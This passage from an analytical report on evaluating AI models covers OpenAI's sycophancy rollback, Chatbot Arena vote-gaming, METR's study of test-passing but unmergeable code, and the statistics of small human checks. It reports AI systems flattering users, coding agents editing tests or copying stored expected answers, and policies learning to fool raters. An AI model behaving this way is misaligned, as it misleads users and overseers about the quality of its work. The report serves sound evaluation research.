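| Hands-on sessions by in-house experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy |
| Two days of monitoring after release | The behaviour did not meet expectations |

The A/B test was not independent of the training. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn better thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Approval was therefore likely to rise whether or not the answers had improved. Users' preference for agreement was a shared error, as defined in the theory section, because it affected both the reward signal and the test. A larger test would have measured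 that error more precisely without removing it.

More time with each answer might not have helped either. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Suppose a tenant asks whether to send the landlord a furious letter, and the model calls the letter brave and honest. The tenant may be delighted with the answer and regret sending the letter only when the landlord replies. However long the tenant spends rating the answer before then, they won't have the information that would change their rating.

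The in-house experts did better. They spend significant time with each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and they know the written principles the model should follow. Their main worry was a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good test results and satisfied users and decided to launch, which it now says was wrong.

Whether developers should trust their testers' instincts depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI does not report. If testers have misgivings before 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, their unease multiplies the odds that an update is bad by four. If the figure for good updates is 70% instead, their unease raises those odds by only about 14%. People also remember a warning more readily once it has come true.

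The role of the thumbs-up signal in the model's sycophancy is also uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases. Several parts of the model had also changed at once. The explanation is plausible because people tend to reward agreement, but it does not isolate the cause.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy tests, improve its other tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. The commitment to stop launches on qualitative evidence matters most here, because testers had noticed something wrong and their concern had not been enough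 to stop the release. Volunteers who describe what bothers them in their own words have a better chance of finding a new failure than a sycophancy test, which checks for one the company already knows about.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. He reports that most feedback on the model has been negative. This is one commentator's reading of scattered reactions, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model. If he is right, though, users noticed a fault that automated graders had rewarded, whereas in 2025 users had helped to reward the fault.

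### Public votes as a target

Companies can also optimise their models for Chatbot Arena, the voting site that supplied the human ratings for the experiment on nine scorers. The models' anonymity prevents people from voting for a favourite company. But voters do not have to check facts before voting, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

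Length and formatting can win votes too. In 2024 the site's operators published a ranking that adjusts for them. The ordinary ranking predicts a vote from the difference between two models' ratings, and the adjusted one adds a term for style:

log-odds that A beats B = (rating of A − rating of B) + γ · (difference in style)

Style means an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold text, and γ measures how strongly voters respond to each of these. Length had the largest effect. The adjustment helps, but a longer answer is sometimes more complete, and the formula then discounts some real quality along with the padding. It also covers only the features the operators listed, so a developer can still win votes with a warmer tone.

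In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating near the top of the table. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rating, but Meta released a different version to the public. When Arena's operators added the public version, it ranked far lower. They said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the rated version to appeal to voters, and they changed their rules. The episode shows that human judgements of one policy can provide very little evidence about another, even when both have the same name. It does not show that the experimental version gave worse answers, because the later votes were about another model.

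#### Choosing the best of 27 models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the Llama 4 release. A handful of companies could test many variants this way and withdraw the scores they did not like. This is best-of-n selection, with whole models in place of answers and public votes in place of a learned scorer.

As an invented example, suppose the 27 variants' ratings have a variance of 200. Differences in quality account for 50 of this, differences in how much the style appeals to voters for another 50, and chance for the remaining 100, because each variant gets a limited number of votes. The best of 27 normal draws lies about two standard deviations above the average, so the highest-rated variant scores about 28 points above a typical one. Of these, 7 points reflect quality, 7 reflect style and 14 are luck. Fresh votes after the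 release would remove the luck but not the 7 points for style, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

Companies can also train on data from the Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even a limited amount of this extra data can improve results on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, by up to 112%. Access to the data is unequal, because the site showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them.

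The operators disputed the paper. They replied that any company could test its models before release, and that the 112% is not a gain in human votes because a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard. The second objection is fair. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a policy score higher with an automated judge on Arena-like prompts, and the gain in human votes might be smaller. The first objection does not remove the problem of selection, since a company that can afford to build 27 variants benefits far more from open access to testing than one that can afford two.

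These findings still shaped the debate in late 2026, when *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cited them and concluded that such rankings measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users on typical queries, rather than how well a model performs in long and consequential work. The point about long work is convincing, because a vote on a short exchange contains little information about a week-long project. But the claim about persuasiveness goes too far, because votes seem to reflect some quality as well. In the experiment on nine scorers, those that were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones also tended to produce policies that voters preferred.

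### Code that passes its tests

A more systematic comparison is possible in software, because most projects already include a slower human judgement. Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, read each proposed change (a "pull request", or PR) and decide whether to merge it into the official code. Many benchmarks use only automated tests, which are much faster.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how far automated tests and project maintainers disagree about AI-written code. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the problems. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, wrote the changes, nearly all of which had passed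 the tests.

METR kept the reviews close to normal practice. Maintainers worked in GitHub, where such reviews usually take place, and did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew the changes had passed tests. METR asked them to overlook missing tests in the submissions, which favoured the models.

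The models' merge rates were only about a third to a half of their test pass rates. But when METR resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models' test pass rate was still 24 percentage points higher than their merge rate, with a standard error of 2.7, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

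The size of the remaining gap depends on what the division assumes, but none of the corrections below closes it. If maintainers accept 35% of the changes that pass the tests, dividing by 0.68 gives 51% as the share that is good enough, assuming maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept 10% of the bad ones, the share falls to 43%. The estimate could also be too low, because maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes. If they would accept only 60% of good changes they had never seen, the share rises to 58%.

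Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure. They rejected others for breaking something elsewhere or failing to solve the original problem, which the tests should have detected. The rejected changes from newer Claude models increasingly had only style faults, while GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for this by having maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found valid work on only one of the 27 problems involved. That sample was not random, and people had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests, so the problem may be more common elsewhere.

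#### How far the parallel goes

People write tests for a specific purpose, so tests, unlike learned scorers, do not acquire odd preferences from training data. METR also did not vary the optimisation pressure or report whether the models had trained against similar tests. Some of the gap may be unrelated to optimisation, since passing tests was never meant to guarantee readable code. METR notes that the models had a single attempt, while a human programmer normally revises a change after feedback, so the gap does not show that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers.

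The comparison is evidence that a measure can be objective, repeatable and screened by people in advance, and still greatly overstate quality compared with experts' normal judgement of the work. It is weaker evidence that the gap grows as models improve. The maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but this difference was not significant at the usual 5% level and shrank when METR included only models that were the best when they were released.

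It also matters for quick checks of programs, because hurried raters themselves rely on tests, as the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment did. METR's maintainers had an advantage beyond extra time, because they knew the rest of the project and could recognise a change that worked in isolation but did harm elsewhere. METR asked them to record how long each review took but does not report the times, so its results cannot separate the effect of time from that of expertise.

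An earlier METR study tested one model on 18 tasks, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Its tasks involved much larger changes than the later study's, with human-written solutions averaging over 500 lines rather than about 17. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the group's follow-up work found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

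Newer models still show a gap between benchmark results and usable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is demanding, and a model that falls short of it can still do a lot of useful work.

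### More work to check in the same time

Human checks also become less thorough when the work gets longer but the time for checking it does not. METR measures the length of work by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the estimates up to February 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figure. The last column of the table compares each estimate with ten minutes, the time limit for checking in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

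| Model | Time horizon | Ten minutes as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes | More than all |
| o1, December 2024 | 40 minutes | 25% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 1.4% |
| Best public models, November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | 0.6% |

In 2023, a rater could have spent ten minutes redoing a whole task at the limit of models' ability, but ten minutes would now cover a small fraction of such a task. Kinniment and colleagues find that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Professionals in the GDPval study spent over an hour comparing pieces of work that take seven hours to produce. At the same ratio, checking a 27-hour task would take about four hours.

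The individual figures are rough. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the latest figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

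The horizons also depend on how METR decides a task is complete. In the study with maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes if passing the tests counted as success, but about 8 minutes if the maintainers had to accept the change. Both estimates involve some extrapolation, because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks. Still, the gap suggests that horizons based on automated scoring may overstate the length of tasks that models can finish to an expert's satisfaction.

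Naam makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside AI companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own correction for unclear or impossible requests, and requiring 80% success always gives a shorter horizon than requiring 50%. If he is right, a person could check almost all of the work that agents do reliably in ten minutes. The longer tasks that people also give agents would remain difficult to check.

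The time spent producing something is an imperfect guide to the time needed to check it. A day of searching for a bug may end in a one-line fix that a maintainer can read in seconds, although confirming that it is correct may mean repeating part of the search. A computer-verifiable mathematical proof may take weeks to write but almost no human time to check, if somebody confirms that it proves the intended statement. A research report has no such shortcut, because each figure in it may depend on a decision that the report does not mention.

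Longer tasks also fail more often, so reviewers have more errors to find. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Nearly two thirds of the longer tasks therefore still failed, and a reviewer with ten minutes for each has to work out which ones.

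## Statistics of a small human check

A developer who cannot review every output has to judge the policy from a sample. The conclusions that sample can support depend on its size, the raters' error rates and how the developer picked the outputs. The calculations are short, and the developer can do most of them before the review starts.

### How many outputs it takes to find a failure

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of the policy's outputs, and a rater who reads a failed output notices the failure with probability s. A random output then leads to a catch with probability ps, and n outputs lead to no catch at all with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one catch, the developer needs

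n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

If 1% of outputs fail, a rater who catches every failure must check 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the rater misses half of the failures, the number rises to 598. It is approximately 3/(ps), where p is the failure rate and s is the rater's sensitivity, the share of failures the rater catches, so halving either p or s doubles the number of outputs to check. Sensitivity may also fall with the failure rate, if raters miss more errors when errors are rare, as people do in visual search.

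The same formula gives an upper limit on the true failure rate when a rater finds no failures in 30 outputs. If the rater misses nothing, the limit is 9.5%, because a policy that fails that often would still produce a clean sample one time in 20. For a rater who misses half of the failures, the limit is 19%.

Many published checks are about this size. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* used 30 prompts. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained small models on medical exam questions, penalising answers that lacked reasoning or put it in the wrong place. They then collected 150 judgements from 15 people, who compared the trained model's answers with an untrained model's. Raters in these studies judged which output was better rather than searching for failures, but the table shows what samples of these sizes could rule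 out if raters had searched and found none.

| Sample | Highest failure rate, rater misses nothing | Highest failure rate, rater misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 outputs | 26% | 52% |
| 30 outputs | 9.5% | 19% |
| 100 outputs | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 150 outputs | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 299 outputs | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The relevant number is how many different outputs people read, not how many judgements they make. Tarek and Beheshti's participants made ten judgements each on average. If all 15 saw the same ten questions, the top row applies rather than the fourth. Tarek and Beheshti also report that people chose the trained model's answer more than five times as often as the untrained model's, with a chi-square statistic of 13.36 for the four possible responses. A preference that strong among 150 judgements would give a statistic of at least 27, so the test may have covered fewer judgements.

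False alarms add to the work. In a sample of 598 outputs with a 1% failure rate, a rater who misses half of the failures will catch about three. If the same rater also objects to 2% of the sound outputs, that adds about 12 false alarms, and somebody will have to examine all 15 or so flagged outputs carefully to find the real failures.

### Correcting for raters' mistakes

A developer who wants to know how many outputs are right, rather than whether a particular failure exists, has to allow for both kinds of rating error. Let t be the true share of right outputs, h the share of right outputs that raters approve, and f the false approval rate. Raters then approve a share

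a = h·t + f·(1 − t)

of all outputs, and solving for t gives

t = (a − f) / (h − f)

In the lease example from the start of the report, raters approved 66% of summaries, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and the formula correctly returns 60%. The correction goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating prevalence with an imperfect test, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for automated judges, whose approval rates developers often publish uncorrected.

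The correction depends on accurate values of h and f, and optimisation can change both. Suppose a policy is right half the time and raters approve 70% of its right outputs, both before and after optimisation. Suppose also that the false approval rate rises from 41% to 65.1%, as it did in one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments.

| | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are right | 50% | 50% |
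| Outputs that raters approve | 55.5% | 67.6% |
| Corrected estimate, using the old f | 50% | 92% |
| Corrected estimate, using the new f | – | 50% |

Without any correction, the developer would see a false improvement of 12 points. Correcting with the old false approval rate increases it to 42 points, because the formula attributes all the extra approvals to extra right outputs and then divides by h − f, which is only 0.29. Someone therefore has to measure the error rates again by carefully judging outputs from the optimised policy.

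Measuring h and f again after optimisation avoids the bias but may not give a usable estimate. Raters then approve wrong outputs almost as often as right ones, so their ratings contain very little information about correctness. Because h − f is only 0.049, the correction magnifies any random error in the approval rate about 20 times. Even if the developer knew h and f exactly, it would take about 36,500 quick ratings to estimate t with a standard error of 5 points. A hundred careful judgements give the same precision without a correction.

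Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrated both problems with automated judges. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions with known answers. Two larger models judged the answers, and he corrected the results using either one set of error rates for both Gemma and Qwen or separate rates for each. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in the last column.

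| Subject and judge | True lead | Uncorrected | One set of error rates | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

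In every row, correcting with one set of error rates gave a worse estimate than not correcting, and the intervals around the corrected estimates excluded the true value. The biology judges were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's. For Mistral Large, h − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates removed most of the false certainty but left the intervals too wide to use.

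Fiedler recommends that anyone who reports a corrected comparison also publish h − f for each model, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one offers only limited reassurance, because in maths the intervals for the difference included zero and the shared correction still gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler's models had different origins, whereas a developer usually compares one policy before and after optimisation. The error rates could be more alike in that case, or less alike if the policy has learned to exploit the judge.

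Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of right outputs differs between the carefully judged sample and the outputs under test, as long as h and f stay the same. Several rival methods lack this property. The correction would therefore help with a policy that had only become more accurate, but not with one whose wrong outputs had become more convincing.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a more favourable case. A language model judged whether 65,704 pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so h − f was 0.84. The paper acknowledges that the correction assumes constant error rates across the full set. This assumption is more plausible when nobody has trained the source of the comments to influence the judge.

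Even when a judge's error rates are constant, averaging careful judgements can give a more precise estimate than using them to measure those error rates and correct the judge's results. Lee and colleagues compare the two methods. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, correction can be more precise only when that accuracy exceeds about 85%, even with unlimited judgements from the judge. None of the seven automated judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met their condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The hurried raters in the experiments on misleading outputs were well below 85% accuracy.

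### Many quick judgements or a few careful ones

Suppose a developer has 50 hours of rating time. It could pay for 1,000 judgements of three minutes or 50 judgements of one hour. The usual way to compare them is by expected squared error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

For a yes-or-no verdict on a policy that is right about half the time, the variance of a single judgement is about 0.25. If, for illustration, careful judgements overstate quality by 2 points and quick ones by 10, the expected squared error is 0.0054 for the careful judgements and 0.0103 for the quick ones, or typical errors of about 7 and 10 points. If the quick judgements overstate quality by only 5 points, their typical error falls to about 5 points and they become the better choice.

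The answer flips at a quick bias of 7.2 points, and a larger budget lowers this threshold:

| Hours | Quick judgements | Careful judgements | Quick bias above which careful judgement is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10 | 15.5 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 7.2 points |
| 500 | 10,000 | 500 | 3.0 points |

A developer with a small budget can reasonably rely on quick ratings, because ten careful judgements would be very noisy. With a large budget, nearly all the remaining error in quick ratings is bias.

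Optimisation can change which option is better. In the illustrative case above, raw approval overstated quality by 5.5 points before optimisation and by about 17.6 points after it. With 50 hours, the quick judgements would have been the right choice for the starting policy but the wrong one for the optimised policy. A developer who chose them early in the project would have had good reason to.

Comparisons between policies favour quick ratings more, because bias that affects both policies equally cancels out. If the 50 hours cover both policies, 25 careful judgements of each estimate the change in quality with a standard error of 14 points. With 500 quick judgements of each, the standard error is only 3 points, but in the illustrative case there is also a bias of 12 points. The quick judgements still have a slightly lower squared error. But if quality had not changed, they would show an improvement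 of 12 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 18. The careful judgements would give an interval of about 28 points either way, which makes it clear that the question is still open. Squared error doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, but the confident mistake seems considerably worse when deciding whether to trust a scorer.

To choose between the two options, the developer also has to know the bias of the quick judgements on the current policy's outputs, and estimating it takes careful judgements of some of those outputs. Spending the whole budget on quick judgements is therefore hard to justify unless earlier work has established the size of the bias.

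### Combining cheap scores with careful judgements

A two-stage design uses both kinds of judgement. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that a machine score every output and that people rate a random sample of them. When every output has the same chance of selection, the estimate is

average machine score on all outputs + average of (human rating − machine score) on the sample

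Suppose a machine judge approves 80% of 10,000 outputs. In a sample of 100, it approves 82 and careful raters approve 61. The machine therefore seems to overstate quality by 21 points, which lowers the estimate for all 10,000 from 80% to 59%. A poor machine judge makes this estimate less precise, but the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the developer controls which outputs people see.

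How much human work the machine scores save depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that they predict. If the developer wants the precision of n* human ratings and has N machine scores, Kim's formula rearranges to

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

With n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and N = 2,000, the developer needs 65 human ratings. Adding more machine scores would save at most five more ratings, because n cannot fall below n*·(1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² is only 0.1, the same 2,000 machine scores reduce the number of human ratings needed from 200 to about 182.

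Quick human ratings could replace the machine scores in the first stage. For yes-or-no verdicts, their R² follows from the same error rates as before:

R² = (h − f)² · t(1 − t) / [a(1 − a)]

Raters who approve 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones reach an R² of 0.64 when half of the outputs are right. In the illustrative case, R² is 0.085 before optimisation and 0.003 after. Quick ratings with an R² this low would save almost no careful work, but they would not mislead anyone in this design.

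R² normally comes from a pilot study, and a pilot on the starting policy may overestimate the value after optimisation. If the developer plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.3, the 65 ratings give the precision of about 92 ratings instead of 200. The developer can see this in the wider confidence interval and collect more ratings.

A related method, prediction-powered inference, can give the machine scores less weight when they predict the human labels badly. In Fiedler's biology test, a version of it was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated a lead of 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. The method needs human labels on each model's own outputs, so it still requires fresh judgements after optimisation.

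These methods treat the human ratings as the truth. If the second-stage raters are in a hurry, they accurately estimate how many outputs hurried people would approve, and that estimate includes the errors hurried people share.

#### When the error rates are only roughly known

A developer can sometimes put limits on raters' error rates without knowing them exactly. Suppose raters approve 67.6% of all outputs, 70% of the right ones (h) and between 41% and 65% of the wrong ones (f). Then between about 51% and 92% of the outputs are right. This range is too wide to be of much use, but a single figure based on last month's f would hide the uncertainty.

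*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) narrows such ranges by combining limits on the judge's error rates with labelled data. The method uses a small set of outputs with both human and machine labels and a large set with machine labels only. It finds the failure rate and judge error rates that make all of these labels most probable, while keeping the error rates within limits derived from the small set. These limits tighten automatically as the small set grows.

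Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals, so each interval should miss the true error rate about a quarter of the time. When it does, the estimate is biased. They accept some bias to reduce random variation, and report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of the methods they compared theirs with. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were the fewest human labels.

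Both sets have to come from the same model. Error-rate limits estimated from the starting policy could exclude the optimised policy's true error rates, and the method would then give a wrong result with high confidence, for the same reason the simple correction does.

### Reading the most suspicious outputs

Random sampling wastes effort when the developer has some idea of where failures are. Outputs with very high scores are good candidates for human checking, because optimisation favours whatever the scorer overrates. Outputs on which two scorers disagree are also good candidates, though scorers that make the same error will not disagree.

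Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 outputs have unusually high scores, and 8% of these contain an exploit, compared with 0.2% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.98%, so a random sample of 200 would contain about two exploits. If the developer took 150 from the high-scoring group and 50 from the rest, the sample would contain about 12, making it far more useful for learning what the exploit looks like.

The raw share in that sample, about 6%, greatly overstates the overall rate. To correct this, the developer weights each group by its true size:

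0.1 × (rate in high-scoring sample) + 0.9 × (rate in ordinary sample)

This gives the right answer on average, but it is only slightly more precise than the random sample, with a standard error of 0.6 points instead of 0.7. A single exploit among the 50 ordinary outputs would add 1.8 points to the estimate. The best sample for finding exploits is therefore not the best one for measuring how common they are.

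The same weighting lets a developer collect more of the careful judgements where the machine scores are poor. In one of Kim's examples, machine scores predict human ratings well in one half of the outputs (R² = 0.8) and badly in the other (0.3). The design that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 in the first half and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both halves equally would take about 101 for the same precision, so the saving is modest. A badly chosen split takes many more, and one that Kim gives needs 195.

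Reweighting requires that every output have some chance of selection. If people review only the outputs that a detector flags, nothing in their reviews shows how many failures the detector missed. The failures they confirm are then a lower bound:

confirmed share = failure rate × share of failures flagged × share of those that reviewers confirm

The last two terms are each at most one, so the confirmed share can't exceed the failure rate as long as reviewers don't confirm false alarms.

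Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) used this kind of review in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. Hidden tests, a check for edited files and several language-model judges flagged suspicious solutions. People then reviewed 27 problems and spot-checked some of the unflagged solutions, so the researchers describe their hacking rates as a lower bound. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 as a judge missed none of the confirmed cases. That is encouraging, but reviewers could have found a hack that every detector missed only through the spot check.

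A random spot check can also put an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 1,000 outputs and careful reviewers confirm 40 failures, so the failure rate is at least 4%. If the reviewers also read 100 random outputs from the other 940 and find no failures, at most about 3% of those 940 are likely to be failures, which puts the overall rate between 4% and about 7%. With a spot check of only 20 outputs, the upper limit on the overall rate would be 17%.

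### Using the same check more than once

These calculations assume that the developer checks once. In practice, a developer who finds a problem changes something and checks again. If a policy fails on 5% of prompts, raters who read 30 outputs and miss nothing will find a failure 79% of the time. Suppose the developer retrains after each failed check and draws a fresh sample, but the retraining never fixes the problem. The policy then has a 70% chance of passing within five checks. The last check looks clean on its own, so the developer should keep a record of the earlier ones and require a larger sample after each failure.

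Choosing between checkpoints by approval rate causes a similar problem. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true approval rate of 60%, and raters judge 100 outputs from each. The highest measured rate will average about 67.5% by luck alone. Fresh ratings would remove this luck, as with Meta's 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. But choosing by approval also makes the human check part of the optimisation, so the chosen checkpoint may have won partly because it misleads raters better than the others, and fresh ratings would not remove that advantage.

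Tuning a judge on a few human labels produces the same kind of overestimate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that scores code quality from 1 to 5. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to those of human experts. With the final instructions, the judge agreed exactly with the experts 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. If the full set includes the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

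Not all of this drop is due to tuning. Senior engineers had scored only the 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39, so the reference also changed. A sample of 15 also gives a very imprecise estimate. Even without any tuning, agreement on 12 out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

Wahi's remedy is to split the cases once, withhold some from the optimiser, and release only the overall pass rate on those. This prevents the optimiser from learning from individual held-out failures, but repeated choices based on the pass rate can still slowly fit the policy to the held-out cases. The largest held-out set had only 19 cases. Its pass rate rose by 10.5 points, while the rate on the training cases rose by 11.1, which Wahi considers good evidence that the improvement was general. But the held-out gain was only two more passes,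 and repeating an unchanged test could move a result by one case. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and Wahi accepts that these could show little except gross failure.

A policy can also reuse a test more directly, by finding the answers. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents found stored results from previous tests and copied the expected answers, scoring 47 out of 47. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%. A faulty test case exposed the copying, because its official answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious breach of contract, which no honest analysis would have done. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

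### When raters change their criteria

Raters may also change what they are measuring as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine professionals built automated graders for a language model that extracted names from 100 tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, and the researchers' software chose the graders that best matched their marks.

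At least five of the nine participants added criteria or reinterpreted existing ones after seeing more outputs. Two began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. Some participants changed earlier marks. One gave bad marks to outputs they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to judge outputs but discover their criteria by judging them.

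This was a small study of people designing graders, not of trained raters applying settled instructions, so the effect may be weaker in an organised rating project. The effect could still distort a check, and more ratings would not fix it. If raters get used to a common fault and stop objecting to it, approval will rise even though the outputs have not improved. If they judge all the starting policy's outputs before the optimised policy's, the whole change in their standards will look like a difference between the policies.

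Randomising the order of the outputs prevents this confusion, because raters then judge both policies by the same mixture of early and late standards. It doesn't settle which standard is right. A developer could first have raters read a varied batch from both policies, discuss it and write down their criteria, then judge a new batch without changing those criteria. Fixing the criteria before anyone has read the optimised outputs would be simpler, but the raters would then have no criteria for faults that nobody had seen yet.
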